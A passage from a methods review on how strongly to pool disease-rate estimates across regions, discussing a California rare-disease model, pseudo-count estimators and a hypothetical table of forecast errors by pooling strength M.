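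Even without this problem, the comparison would give no guidance on M, because each parameter in the mixed versions was either identical in all regions or entirely separate, never partially pooled. The scores measure fit to the data used for estimation, so they do not show which version would forecast best. Full sharing also had a modest advantage over separate fits, and in some regions the separate fits followed the severe form better.

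### Counties with no recorded cases

*Learning from Neighbors with PHIBP* (Fong, James and Lee, 2025) covers the case of a disease that a county has never reported. Fong, James and Lee used yearly counts of 36 less common infectious diseases in California's 58 counties, fitting their model to 2001–2014 and testing it on 2015–2023. Many of these counts are zero. In 2023, for example, all 144 of California's cases of listeriosis, a food-borne infection, were in 28 counties.

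The model gives each disease a statewide rate and draws each county's rate from a distribution that depends on it. In the simpler of two versions, that distribution is a gamma and the counts are Poisson. For a given statewide rate λ, the county's estimate is therefore

county rate = (cases + c × λ) / (exposure + 1)

where c is a constant for the county. This is the pseudo-count estimator, with one invented unit of exposure. The other version uses a generalised gamma process, which allows for a more varied collection of rare diseases.

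The ordinary gamma prior and the generalised version both led to predictions of some cases in counties that had recorded none in 14 years. The generalised version had a higher likelihood on the test years, and its predictions for zero-count counties were usually higher and closer to the later counts. The published plots show 12 of several hundred such combinations of county and disease. The shape of the prior matters even when the data are all zeros, and the ordinary gamma seems to have predicted too few cases.

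Fong and colleagues compared the two pooled versions only with each other, not with an unpooled one, so the gain from pooling is unknown. The missing comparison matters less for zero counts, where a raw rate would predict no cases. Their model has no transmission between people and no growth over time, so it is more relevant to rare events such as deaths than to the transmission rate β.

### Testing several pooling strengths

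None of these evaluations tested a compartmental forecast at several values of M. The HIV studies compared several numbers of artificial tests, but scored them on randomly withheld observations from the same period. The only study to compare pooling strengths on later data was *Pooling ETAS triggering parameters across subduction margins*, an earthquake study in which forecasts got steadily worse as pooling weakened. The best setting for aftershocks gives no guidance on the best M for recovery rates.

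The indirect evidence supports sharing information where local data are scarce, but not imposing national values on large regions that differ. It doesn't show which value of M is best. The hierarchical models estimated the amount of pooling from their data, so their success supports estimating M the same way rather than fixing it at a particular value. None of the hub comparisons covers districts with about ten active cases.

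A hypothetical calculation shows how much data a direct test would need. It assumes that many districts each have 70 case-days a week, that their true removal rates vary as an M of 200 implies, and that a forecaster predicts next week's removals from this week's data. The table gives the expected squared error of that prediction, of which 7.0 comes from unavoidable chance variation.

| Pooling strength (M) | Expected squared error |
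|---|---|
| 0 (raw rate) | 14.0 |
| 40 | 10.2 |
| 200 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 |
| Unlimited (national rate) | 9.5 |

About 35 district-weeks would be enough for the difference between the raw rate and an M of 200 to reach twice its standard error. Distinguishing an M of 200 from an M of 1,000 would take about 400 district-weeks. A country with 100 such districts could collect that many in a month if their errors were independent, but superspreading and batch reporting would make the test take longer.
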